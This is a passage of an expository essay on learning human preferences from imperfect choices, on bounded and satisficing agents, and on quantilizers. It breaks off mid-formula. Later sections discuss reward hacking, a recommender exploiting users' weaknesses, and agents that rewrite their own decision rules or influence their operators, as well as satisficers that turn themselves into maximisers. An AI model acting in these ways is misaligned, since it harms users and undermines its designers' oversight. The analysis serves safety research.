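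Telling a mistake from a preference is hard partly because a researcher has to know what the chooser wants before calling a choice improvable, and the choices are often the main evidence of that. Bernheim and colleagues would rather miss some improvable choices than wrongly call good ones improvable, since governments may use such findings to justify overruling people.

More evidence can narrow the possible explanations for a particular choice. A researcher could show the house owner his 30, 45 and 25 per cent chances and ask again whether he would take the $16,000. If he now refuses, he had probably misunderstood what waiting offered. If he still accepts, he may dislike the risk or may still be using a shortcut. A machine trying to infer his preferences from his choices would face the same ambiguity.

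## Learning what people want from imperfect choices

A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs a reward to pursue, and designers often struggle to write one down. They can instead have the machine infer it from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in 2000, the machine observes a person's actions and looks for the reward that best explains them. A machine that only copied the person would never do better than she does, and it would have nothing to copy in situations where it hasn't observed her. In preference-based reward learning, people compare two pieces of behaviour, or two answers from a chatbot, and the machine looks for a reward that ranks them the same way. Developers of language models use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a reward to people's comparisons and then train the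 model to earn it.

Both methods rely on some version of Bayes' rule:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) · P(R)

where R is a possible reward and ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate P(choices | R), the machine needs to know how someone who wanted R would choose, including how often she would err and in which direction. The most common assumption is Boltzmann-rational choice, under which the logarithm of the odds between two options is β times the difference in their rewards.

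A wrong assumption about how people choose can reverse what a machine infers about their preferences. Suppose again that 80 out of 100 house owners accept $16,000 when refusing is worth $17,700 on average, and that they care only about the average price. A machine that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will infer that they prefer accepting, because under that rule the better option is always more likely to be chosen. More data will only make it more confident. But if it is given β and how strongly the owners' habits favour accepting, it will infer from the same 80 acceptances that refusing is worth about $1,700 more to them.

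### The scale problem

Even when people follow the Boltzmann rule, their choices don't reveal β and the reward separately. Suppose someone choosing between two lunches picks the first 73 per cent of the time. The odds are 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so β times the difference in utility is about 1. She may be a careful person who hardly minds which lunch she gets (β = 10, difference = 0.1), or a careless one who minds a great deal (β = 0.1, difference = 10). If we watched her choose for another year, we could estimate the 73 per cent more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which she is.

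This does little harm if β is the same for all her choices, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which actions are best. But it causes errors when β varies. Suppose she also picks one of two insurance policies 73 per cent of the time, but finds the policies hard to compare, so β is 0.01 per dollar for insurance and 1 per dollar for lunches. The better lunch is then worth $1 more to her, and the better policy $100 more. A machine that uses a single β will treat the two choices as equally important. It will make the same kind of error if it pools the choices of careful and careless people.

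A choice with known stakes can help the machine estimate β. If she takes a dollar over nothing 73 per cent of the time, β is about 1 per dollar for that choice. But to apply that estimate to insurance, the machine must still assume that she is equally careful there. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) points out the same ambiguity in earlier work on simulated diners, where someone who chose very randomly could look like someone who valued all the restaurants nearly equally.

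### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem is much worse if the machine doesn't know what kind of errors people make. They split a person into a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her skills and biases. Her policy π is the result of running the planner on the reward:

p(R) = π

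Even if the machine has learned π completely and can predict what she would do in every situation, her behaviour can't rule out any reward. This is because any reward, even a wish to lose money, can be paired with a planner that ignores its reward and always produces π, and that pair predicts her behaviour perfectly.

Some of the pairs that fit are very simple. Let R_π be a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Three explanations then fit equally well:

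1. She wants R_π and always takes the action with the highest reward. That action is the one she takes.
2. She wants the negative of R_π, which gives −1 to the action she takes and 0 to the others, and she always takes the action with the lowest reward. That is again the action she takes.
3. She is indifferent to everything, so every action is worth 0, and her planner produces π anyway.

The opposite reward can also explain her behaviour. If p and R are her true planner and reward, a second planner could reverse the sign of any reward it receives and then do what p would do. Given −R, this planner recovers R and produces π. Someone who wants money and is fairly good at getting it therefore behaves exactly like someone who hates money and is bad at avoiding it.

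This leaves the machine with no safe plan. Suppose that under some reward R its best available plan scores 10 and its worst scores −10, so the largest possible loss is 20. If the machine's plan scores 0 or less under R, it falls at least 10 short of the best. If it scores more than 0 under R, it scores less than 0 under −R, where the best plan also scores 10, so it falls more than 10 short. Since the person's behaviour is consistent with both rewards, any plan the machine chooses could lose at least half of the maximum.

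### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. In a later version of the argument, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation that fits produces π when its planner is run on its reward, and a few more lines of code can then turn π into any of the three simple pairs. The first, for example, needs only R_π and a loop that finds the largest number. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation. The double of the correct explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

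These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is the shortest to write. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is much longer than the three simple ones. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle which choices count as irrational, a question that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, answer differently.

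The theorem is less alarming if we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This mild assumption rules out the strangest explanations, in which a person minimises her reward or wants nothing, but it doesn't rule out perfect maximisation. On that explanation, the owner who took $16,000 after hearing about his neighbour's $14,000 wanted exactly that. To call his choice a mistake, an observer has to assume that he doesn't care about his neighbour's price, which is plausible but doesn't follow from his behaviour.

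Mindermann and Armstrong call such premises normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples, including that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that someone's moral values should outweigh her tastes. They think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand.

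Resource rationality could supply another assumption, that people's planners are about as good as their brains allow. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this extremely difficult to put into practice. They also object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected them to pursue. In the experiments on planning and learning, many people did worse than their measured limits required, so a machine that attributed every shortfall to limits would interpret some of their mistakes as preferences.

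### Limited search and limited memory

Researchers who build reward learners usually restrict the kinds of planner they consider. The most familiar restriction is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of choosing an option depends on how good the options are, but not on how hard they are to find. Suppose a woman in a maze prefers the orange exit to the blue one and takes it when it is easy to find. In a second maze, the path to the orange exit is just as long but harder to work out, and she takes the blue one. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in both mazes.

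Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replaced the noise with a limit on how long a person searches. Their method requires a search procedure that gives a usable answer whenever it stops. Running such a procedure for 20 steps also produces the answers for every shorter search, so an observer can compare many possible limits with little extra computation. On simulated maze walkers that searched this way, the method correctly predicted 44 per cent of moves, against 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model.

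The advantage nearly disappeared with real people. In chess, the method predicted 44.17 per cent of moves when it fitted a separate limit for each level of player. A rival model, which varied how much players relied on their first impression of a move, predicted 43.77 per cent. In a game where one person describes a colour for another to pick out, the method was slightly better than a Boltzmann model in one comparison and slightly worse in another. Still, the search limits it inferred for chess players rose with their skill and with the time they had, as they should if the limits measure something real.

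Forgetting can also make sensible behaviour look odd. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who act optimally on what they remember. Each person starts in a corridor with a room at one end and a fork at the other. The room contains an object, and she earns a reward by reaching the branch of the fork with the matching object. At every step, she has a fixed probability of losing each memory of having seen the object. With perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the correct branch. At a 40 per cent rate of forgetting, she spends longer looking, and at 70 per cent she sometimes turns back to check. With no memory, she guesses without looking. A machine that didn't account for forgetting might infer from the return trips that she likes the room.

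Zhu and colleagues then had a program estimate the rate of forgetting from her moves. After 100 steps, its estimates were off by an average of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Early on, different rates could look alike, and in one run with a true rate of 0.4, the program also assigned a high probability to 0.6 for a while. The researchers also trained an assistant that could remind her what she had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell her where to go. It mostly did not intervene when people had good memories, gave reminders to moderately forgetful people, and gave more direct instructions to those who would immediately forget a reminder.

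These results show that an observer who knows nearly everything else can infer a limit from behaviour. The program was given the maze, the goal and the form that forgetting takes, so it had to estimate only one number and never had to infer what the person wanted. Zhu and colleagues tested no real people, and they acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated.

### People who are still learning

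A film viewer may try comedies and documentaries for months before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a machine can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning them. The viewer knows how much she enjoys each film, but the machine observes only which films she picks. The paper gives proofs about two kinds of learner and includes no experiment.

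One kind of imperfect chooser is the no-regret learner, whose average reward approaches what she would have averaged by always taking the best option. The machine can do almost as well by guessing that her last choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than hers.

But it can't learn how much she likes anything else. Suppose she picks thrillers from the first day and never tries another genre. She may love thrillers and get nothing from the others, or she may enjoy every genre equally. She has no regret in either case, so she counts as a successful learner, and the machine can't tell the two cases apart however long it watches. If thrillers then became unavailable, it would have no basis for choosing what to offer.

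The other kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that become more accurate over time. If the machine knows β, it can infer how much more she values one genre than another from how often she picks each. When β is 1 and she ends up choosing thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent, thrillers are worth about 1 more to her than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the machine's average error shrinks to zero once she has tried every option. Their bound on the error is weaker when she chooses some options very rarely.

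The positive result therefore depends on knowing β, which choices alone can't reveal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that the Boltzmann rule doesn't describe a person with limited computing power, since following it exactly requires a perfect estimate of what every option is worth. They leave more realistic learners to future work.

### When mistakes are informative

A system that infers a viewer's preferences from her choices can learn more if she sometimes picks the film she likes less. If she always picked the one she liked more, her choices would show only which film she preferred. But if she picks the wrong film less often when the difference is larger, the frequency of her mistakes also shows how much she prefers one film to the other.

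Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and calculated what a machine could infer about the reward if it knew exactly how the simulated person erred. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, at some level of severity. The exception was a distortion of gains and losses based on prospect theory.

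In one driving simulation, each driver had one of four rewards, which differed in how much weight they put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it (0.004 nats of information, when identifying the reward exactly would take 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared less about speed, but drove off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching them revealed 0.70 nats, enough to halve the number of possible rewards.

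The benefit depends on having the right model of the error. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A machine that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will conclude that the larger reward is worth little more to her than the small one. In these simulations, assuming Boltzmann rationality could lead to worse conclusions than ignoring the person's behaviour. A machine that knew the kind of error but not its severity often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. These results are a good reason to study people's errors. However, Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a single, consistent kind of irrationality, whereas real people have several at once, and the theorem about planners still applies to a machine that has to discover them from behaviour.

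### Giving some comparisons less weight

RLHF usually assumes one β for everyone and every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The β for that comparison is then

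β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. The judge looks at the answer and not only at the question, so someone who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They simulated human labels in which the biased answer beat the correct one in three of every four comparisons. A small language model gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training and 67.6 per cent after training on these labels. When β was the same for every comparison, training reduced the share of correct answers to about 1.8 per cent.

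| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

No fixed β could have solved the problem, for the same reason that none could explain the house owners. If three of four labels favour the biased answer, any positive β shared by all four ranks that answer higher. The correct answer ranks higher here only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label.

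The method therefore depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85 per cent accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that the judge detected with less than 55 per cent accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge when it consistently got the direction wrong.

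The judge supplies a normative assumption that isn't in the choices. Relying on that assumption works when a question has a right answer, as most of these did, but the experiment doesn't show that a judge can tell a bias from an unusual taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they override people only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. That reply is weaker for patterns such as loss aversion, because economists still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

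People may also give misleading comparisons because they misjudge what the machine can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider a labeller choosing whether a self-driving car should take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives flawlessly. If the car sometimes swerves but the labeller thinks it is flawless, she may teach it to drive along the cliff.

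In one simulation, a machine moved around a grid with cliffs, and the share of its steps that were random varied by condition. When it took random steps half the time, it averaged −7.36 points if the simulated labeller knew this and −8.45 if the labeller assumed it never did. When it never took random steps, it averaged 7.92 points if the labeller knew this and 3.47 if the labeller assumed it did so half the time. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four conditions. In the other, the machine took random steps a tenth of the time and did better when the labeller assumed it never did.

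Dandekar and colleagues then showed people a video of a simulated car that drove either safely or into obstacles, and asked them to compare pairs of new clips. The 46 people who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than the 46 who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed clearly from a third that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The result is still reasonable evidence that people can prefer the slow road because they doubt the car, as well as because they dislike risk. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the machine's current behaviour, and warn that someone could manipulate the answers by showing a selective one.

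### Knowledge that a machine can exploit

A machine that models people's mistakes well enough to infer what they want can also exploit those mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from 1,000 and earns a reward whenever the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that may or may not match the user's preferences and five others, such as cliffhangers, that play on her weaknesses. She is more likely to finish a video that matches both her preferences and her weaknesses, but she benefits only from the match with her preferences.

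A recommender that had information on both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points a day worse off than if they had done something else. When a recommender picked the video each user would like best, users finished 46 per cent and were about 3 points a day better off. Recommenders that started with less information also harmed users. At first, the one with information only on weaknesses did the most harm and the one with information only on preferences did the least, though users of the latter fared worse as it learned their weaknesses.

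Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases first and deducing the values from behaviour. Their figures are weak support for this, because the results follow from how they defined the users' benefit and chance of finishing a video. The advice is also hard to follow when a person's choices are the main evidence of her values, since the machine then needs some model of her errors.

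In the simulation, the recommender harmed users because it combined a model of their weaknesses with a reward for finished videos. A recommender rewarded for serving users' interests could have used the same model without harming them. But designers are likely to find a good reward only by trial and error, correcting their assumptions as they see what the system does. Until they find one, the system may predict people's mistakes accurately while still optimizing for the wrong goal.

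## Building a learner that does its best with limited capacity

Even if designers give a machine the right reward, it will fall short of the highest reward possible because its experience, memory and computing power are limited. The simplest justification for a learning agent that is not fully optimal is therefore that no real machine can be fully optimal.

Researchers often measure a learner's shortfall by its regret, the reward it misses by not choosing the best option every time:

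Regret = E[ Σ (r* − rₜ) ]

where r* is what the best option pays on average, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the sum runs over T steps. This compares the learner with someone who knew the best option from the start, so a learner that has to find it by trial and error can't avoid some regret.

### When the best option takes too long to find

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, argue that a learner with limited time should often look for a good option instead of the best one. In an example like theirs, a slot machine has 1,000 arms. Each arm pays the same amount every time, and the amounts range evenly from 0 to 1. A player who tries new arms one at a time needs about 10 tries on average to find one that pays more than 0.9, and about 100 to find one that pays more than 0.99. To be sure of finding the best arm, she has to try all 1,000. With a million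 arms, the first two numbers would stay the same, but she would need a million tries to be sure of finding the best.

How high the player should set her standard depends on how long she will play. The table gives the average reward per pull for three players. Two keep the first arm that meets their standard, and the third tries every arm before settling on the best.

| Total pulls | Settles above 0.9 | Settles above 0.99 | Tries every arm first |
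|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.681 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Some popular learning methods ignore this. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given what the learner has seen so far. If the number of arms is unlimited, some untried arm is always better than any the learner has found, so Thompson sampling never pulls the same arm twice. Russo and Van Roy work out the loss when a discount factor γ makes each reward count slightly less than the one before. With γ = 0.99, the rewards add up to at most 100. Thompson sampling loses 50 on average, while settling for the first arm above a suitable level loses at most 10.

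In this simple case, the player who settles gives nothing up. With γ = 0.99, the rule that earns the most on average is to keep the first arm that pays more than about 0.91, so a fully optimal agent that had to discover the payoffs would do the same. Only someone who already knew the payoffs could do better on average. Such exact solutions are rare, however. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, note that the standard method for finding the optimal rule is practical only for problems of modest size. In larger problems, designers need another way to decide how much a learner should try to find out.

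### Choosing what to learn

A learning target is whatever the learner is trying to identify, such as the best arm or the first arm within 0.1 of the best. Some targets take more information to identify than others. If each of 1,000 arms is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best takes about 10 bits. Identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits regardless of the number of arms, because that arm is probably among the first few.

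Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent compute its own target. They use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study how far one can compress a message, such as a photograph, without losing too much quality. Here the agent compresses what there is to know about its environment, and the loss of quality is lost reward. For a tolerated shortfall D, the least information the agent needs is

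R(D) = min I(W; A) subject to E[ (r* − r(A))² ] ≤ D

where W is the environment, A is the target action, r(A) is its average reward, and I is the mutual information between environment and action. Because the formula squares the shortfall, D = 0.01 corresponds to a typical loss of 0.1 per step. When D is zero, the agent has to identify an optimal action. As D grows, it needs less information, until it can act without learning anything.

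The designer sets a number β, and the agent looks for the target that minimises the information required plus β times the average squared shortfall. The solution has the same form as the café diner's choice rule, but squared shortfall replaces utility, and the agent's average behaviour serves as the base policy. At each step, the agent computes this target from its current beliefs, draws one possible environment from them, and takes the target action for that environment.

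A fixed target such as "the first arm within 0.1 of the best" doesn't change as the agent learns more, and another target might be easier to learn and lose no more reward. In simulations with 50 arms, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) found that computed targets gave a substantially better trade-off between information and reward. In simulations with 10 arms by Arumugam and colleagues, the agent tried to learn so little when β was 100 or less that its regret kept growing at a steady rate. When β was very high, it behaved like Thompson sampling. At some values in between, it settled on the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did.

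Arumugam and colleagues also prove a limit on regret for an agent that always acts on the ideal target. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are K arms, then over T steps

Regret ≤ √( ½ · K · T · R(D) ) + T · √D

with R(D) in nats. The first term limits the reward lost while learning, and the second limits the reward lost by settling for the target. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 pulls, an agent that insists on the best arm has a guaranteed regret of no more than about 5,900. If it accepts the typical loss that comes with taking the first arm within 0.1 of the best, the guarantee improves to about 4,600. Both figures are very cautious, partly because they also cover arms whose payoffs vary from pull to pull. In the table, the player who settled above 0.9 had a regret of only about 500.

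The guarantee has other limitations. The second term grows in proportion to time, so a tolerance that suits a short task is wasteful in a long one. The regret is also an average over the environments the agent initially thought possible, so the guarantee may fail if those beliefs were wrong. The method also reduces how much the agent has to learn, but not how much it has to compute. To find its target, the agent has to compare every action across many imagined environments, and Arumugam and colleagues used 50,000 of them in a simulation with just three arms. A machine with little processing power might do better with a cruder target.

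The same approach works when actions have lasting effects, with a simplified model of the environment as the learning target. An exact model of a robot's surroundings would require nearly perfect physics, but the robot can ignore details that hardly affect the value of its actions. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent as aiming for a deliberately suboptimal policy. The designer has no doubts about the reward, but accepts a shortfall because removing it would take too much learning.

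### A world bigger than the agent

Someone with enough patience will eventually find the best of 1,000 arms, but Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think many real problems are different. According to their big world hypothesis, the world is often so much larger than the agent that the agent could not represent the optimal policy even with infinite data (Amii, 2023, summarising a talk by Javed). Sutton says in the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations suited to the part of the world it is in and learn new ones when it moves on.

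Suppose a courier can remember the street plans of only 10 of a city's 1,000 districts, and her employer sends her to a different district each month. If she learned 10 plans once and never replaced them, she would have the right one about 1 per cent of the time. If she learns the new district on the first day of each month and forgets an old one, she has the right plan on 29 days out of 30. She has to keep learning even though the streets never change. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes this as tracking the world instead of memorising it.

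Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put the idea into mathematics. They define an agent's capacity as the most information its memory can hold about everything it has observed. Its error is the average KL divergence between the best predictions anyone could make from the full history and the best predictions it can make from its memory. They propose two requirements for a simulated big world:

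- Extra capacity should always help substantially, with the lowest possible error falling as a power of capacity. In the simplest case, ten times the capacity reduces the error to a tenth.
- The best agent of any limited size should never stop learning.

Kumar and colleagues divide the error into two parts. The first is useful information that the agent had but forgot, and the second is useful information in a new observation that it failed to take in. If an agent's memory stops changing while new observations still contain useful information about the future, the second part can't be zero.

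This argument depends on the world as well as on the agent's size. If the courier's employer picked a district at random every morning, learning yesterday's streets would not help her today, and any 10 plans would serve her as well as any others. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can sometimes do its best with a fixed policy, but they exclude environments where this is true because they consider them unrealistic. A small agent should therefore keep learning when its recent experience predicts what comes next better than the knowledge it would have to forget.

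In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that a limit on information is hard to measure or enforce, and that imposing one seems arbitrary when researchers can build a larger agent. They instead make the agent part of its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid that can carry out any computation and whose cells turn black or white according to their neighbours. An agent in this world would be a finite pattern of cells, so the world would always be larger, however much the agent grew.

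Lewandowski and colleagues also give the agent a new goal, which they call interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Repeating one action scores low because it is simple, and acting at random scores low because the past doesn't help to predict it. They prove that an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal is limited by its capacity and, if it stops learning, does worse than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the practical version, which measures how much continued learning improves the agent's predictions. It doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, has to keep learning.

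Their experiment suggests that continual learning is also difficult in practice. A standard deep neural network could not sustain its interactivity, but a simpler, linear network could, and it did better with more layers.

Sutton criticises today's language models on these grounds because their weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use them. But Kumar and colleagues define an agent's memory to include anything it retains. A model that keeps notes on a task is therefore still learning in their sense, within the limits of what it can store and use.

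### Measuring how well machines do

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to measure how rational a trained agent is once it is in use. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is working, and add up how much value the agent's actions lose by comparison. They then ask how far this loss can differ from the loss in training. The two can differ because the environment has changed, as when a car that learned on dry roads has to drive on ice, or because the agent learned from a limited number of attempts and may have drawn the wrong general lessons from them.

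Their theory suggests that agents should do better if designers keep the learned value estimates simple or randomly vary the training environment, and worse if the environment changes after training. Experiments with a standard learning algorithm in two small simulated worlds, a taxi service and a walk along a cliff, supported all three predictions. These measurements help identify the source of a shortfall, but they compare the agent with a perfect one, so an agent that makes excellent use of a weak processor can get the same score as one that wastes a powerful processor.

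One limited resource for a language model is the text it writes while working out an answer. It produces this text in small pieces called tokens, each of which takes computing time. A resource-rational model would keep reasoning only while more tokens were likely to improve the answer enough to justify that time. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether models reason economically even without explicit rewards for short reasoning.

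Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 puzzles to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models. Each puzzle is like a row of 3 to 16 switches, two of which control a lamp. The model receives the results of several trials and the rule that connects the two switches to the lamp, and has to identify those switches. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that don't fit.

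The models mostly tested pairs when there were few switches and relied increasingly on elimination when there were more. They wrote more when there were more switches or trials. The models trained to reason at length were almost always right, while models that had to answer immediately soon did little better than chance. The models used elimination less under the XOR rule, where the lamp lights if exactly one of the two switches is on, and the Qwen models hardly used it.

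Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any explicit reward for saving computation. They attribute the XOR result to elimination ruling out pairs more slowly under that rule, but simple arithmetic suggests otherwise. Sixteen switches make 120 pairs. Suppose half the switches are on in a trial. If the lamp needs both of its switches on, a lit lamp leaves 28 possible pairs and an unlit lamp leaves 92, for an average of 77 when every pair is equally likely. Under XOR, a lit lamp leaves 64 pairs and an unlit lamp leaves 56, for an average of 60, so elimination removes more pairs per trial on average. The models may have avoided elimination under XOR because the remaining pairs are harder to keep track of, which could still be a sensible use of limited resources, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

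The experiment is good evidence that models adapt their method to the puzzle, but weak evidence that they use tokens efficiently, because almost any method takes longer on a larger puzzle. To find out whether a model stops at the right point, researchers would have to set a penalty for each token, measure how much accuracy each additional stretch of reasoning adds, and test whether the model writes less when the penalty rises.

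### How much a limit excuses

As with the house owner who used a threshold, limited capacity justifies only the part of a machine's shortfall that it could not have avoided with the resources it had. That part shrinks as machines improve. Settling for the first arm above 0.9 is sensible for a player with 100 pulls, but with a million pulls she would lose nearly 5 per cent of what she could earn. In a big world some shortfall is always unavoidable, because even a much larger agent can't represent everything, though it can disappear for a particular task such as noughts and crosses, which any modern computer can play perfectly.

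An agent of this kind still pursues its reward as effectively as its resources allow, and designers should remove its limits when they can. This justification therefore gives them no reason to hold an agent back the way the owner who distrusted high bids held back her estate agent.

### When a small shortfall grows

An agent's limits can create a danger that a perfect maximiser would not pose. Some agents may be able to change their own decision rules, directly by editing their code or indirectly, for instance by influencing the people who run them. Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved that, under certain assumptions, this ability is harmless in a perfect maximiser because the agent judges every change by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this result fails for an agent that only comes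 close to maximising.

Suppose an agent earns up to 1 per step and discounts the future with γ = 0.99, so that the most it can earn is 100. When it starts, its plan is within ε = 0.1 of the best possible total. That plan may include replacing its decision rule with a worse one later. Viewed from the start, a loss of δ from step t onward counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ, and the plan qualifies as long as this is no more than ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as

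min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

The second entry, here 100, is the most the agent could lose at any point. The possible loss is 0.27 at step 101 and 15 at step 501. By step 689, the agent may lose everything it could still have earned, even though its original plan was 99.9 per cent as good as the best.

Tětek and colleagues find that other imperfections don't grow in this way. If an agent maximises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too short a horizon, it has no reason to adopt a rule that looks worse by its own standards. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 out of 100, however long it runs. But this limit assumes the utility function is nearly right in every situation, and a proxy reward may be badly wrong in some of them.

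These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself freely and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. The loss can grow only because the agent is guaranteed to be near-optimal at the start but not later. An agent that stayed within 0.1 of the best at every step would never lose more than 0.1. To ensure this, designers would have to keep checking the agent as it changes or prevent it from rewriting itself.

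## Building an agent that stops at good enough

The owner who distrusted the highest bidders told her estate agent to take the first reasonable offer. A designer who distrusts a machine's reward can try the same thing by telling the machine to accept any plan whose expected reward reaches a set threshold. People satisfice to save effort, but this machine may be able to find a higher-scoring plan. The designer hopes it won't look for one, because the highest-scoring plans are the most likely to involve reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward in ways the designer didn't want.

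### What a threshold lets through

A threshold rules out plans that score too low but sets no upper limit. If the owner asks for at least $15,000, an ordinary sale at $15,500 and a fraud that brings in $25,000 both pass. Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer, and the buyers determine the order of the offers. But a machine generates its own plans, so its behaviour depends on which acceptable plan its search reaches first.

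An extreme plan may also be the easiest one to find. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) imagines a machine that must raise the expected number of paperclips to 9. If it can edit its own code, it can reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser, which will do at least as well as a satisficer. When the job is complicated and the edit is simple, the edit is the easier route. The machine could also build a separate maximiser, which might keep running after the target is reached.

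A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has to change itself to meet its target of 9 expected paperclips. On a game show, it gets 8 paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and it gets 10 if it refuses. The satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse and so expects 9, which means the satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. A machine that commits to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without editing its code, but it would still be acting as a maximiser.

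Capping the utility, so that extra paperclips are worth nothing, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong points out that such a machine still maximises, and might keep recounting its paperclips to be more certain that it has enough. His argument shows that a satisficer's threshold doesn't rule out extreme plans, though the satisficer may still choose a milder plan that also passes.

### Picking at random from the best tenth

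Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formal version of satisficing. It needs a base policy, such as the way a careful person would act, and a fraction q. (The letter q no longer stands for the base policy itself.) The agent then follows four steps:

1. List the actions the base policy might take, with their probabilities.
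2. Rank them by expected utility.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one would exceed q, count only the part that fits.
4. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

Let b(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The fourth step divides the kept probabilities by q so that they sum to one, and all other actions get zero. Therefore

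Q(a) ≤ b(a) / q

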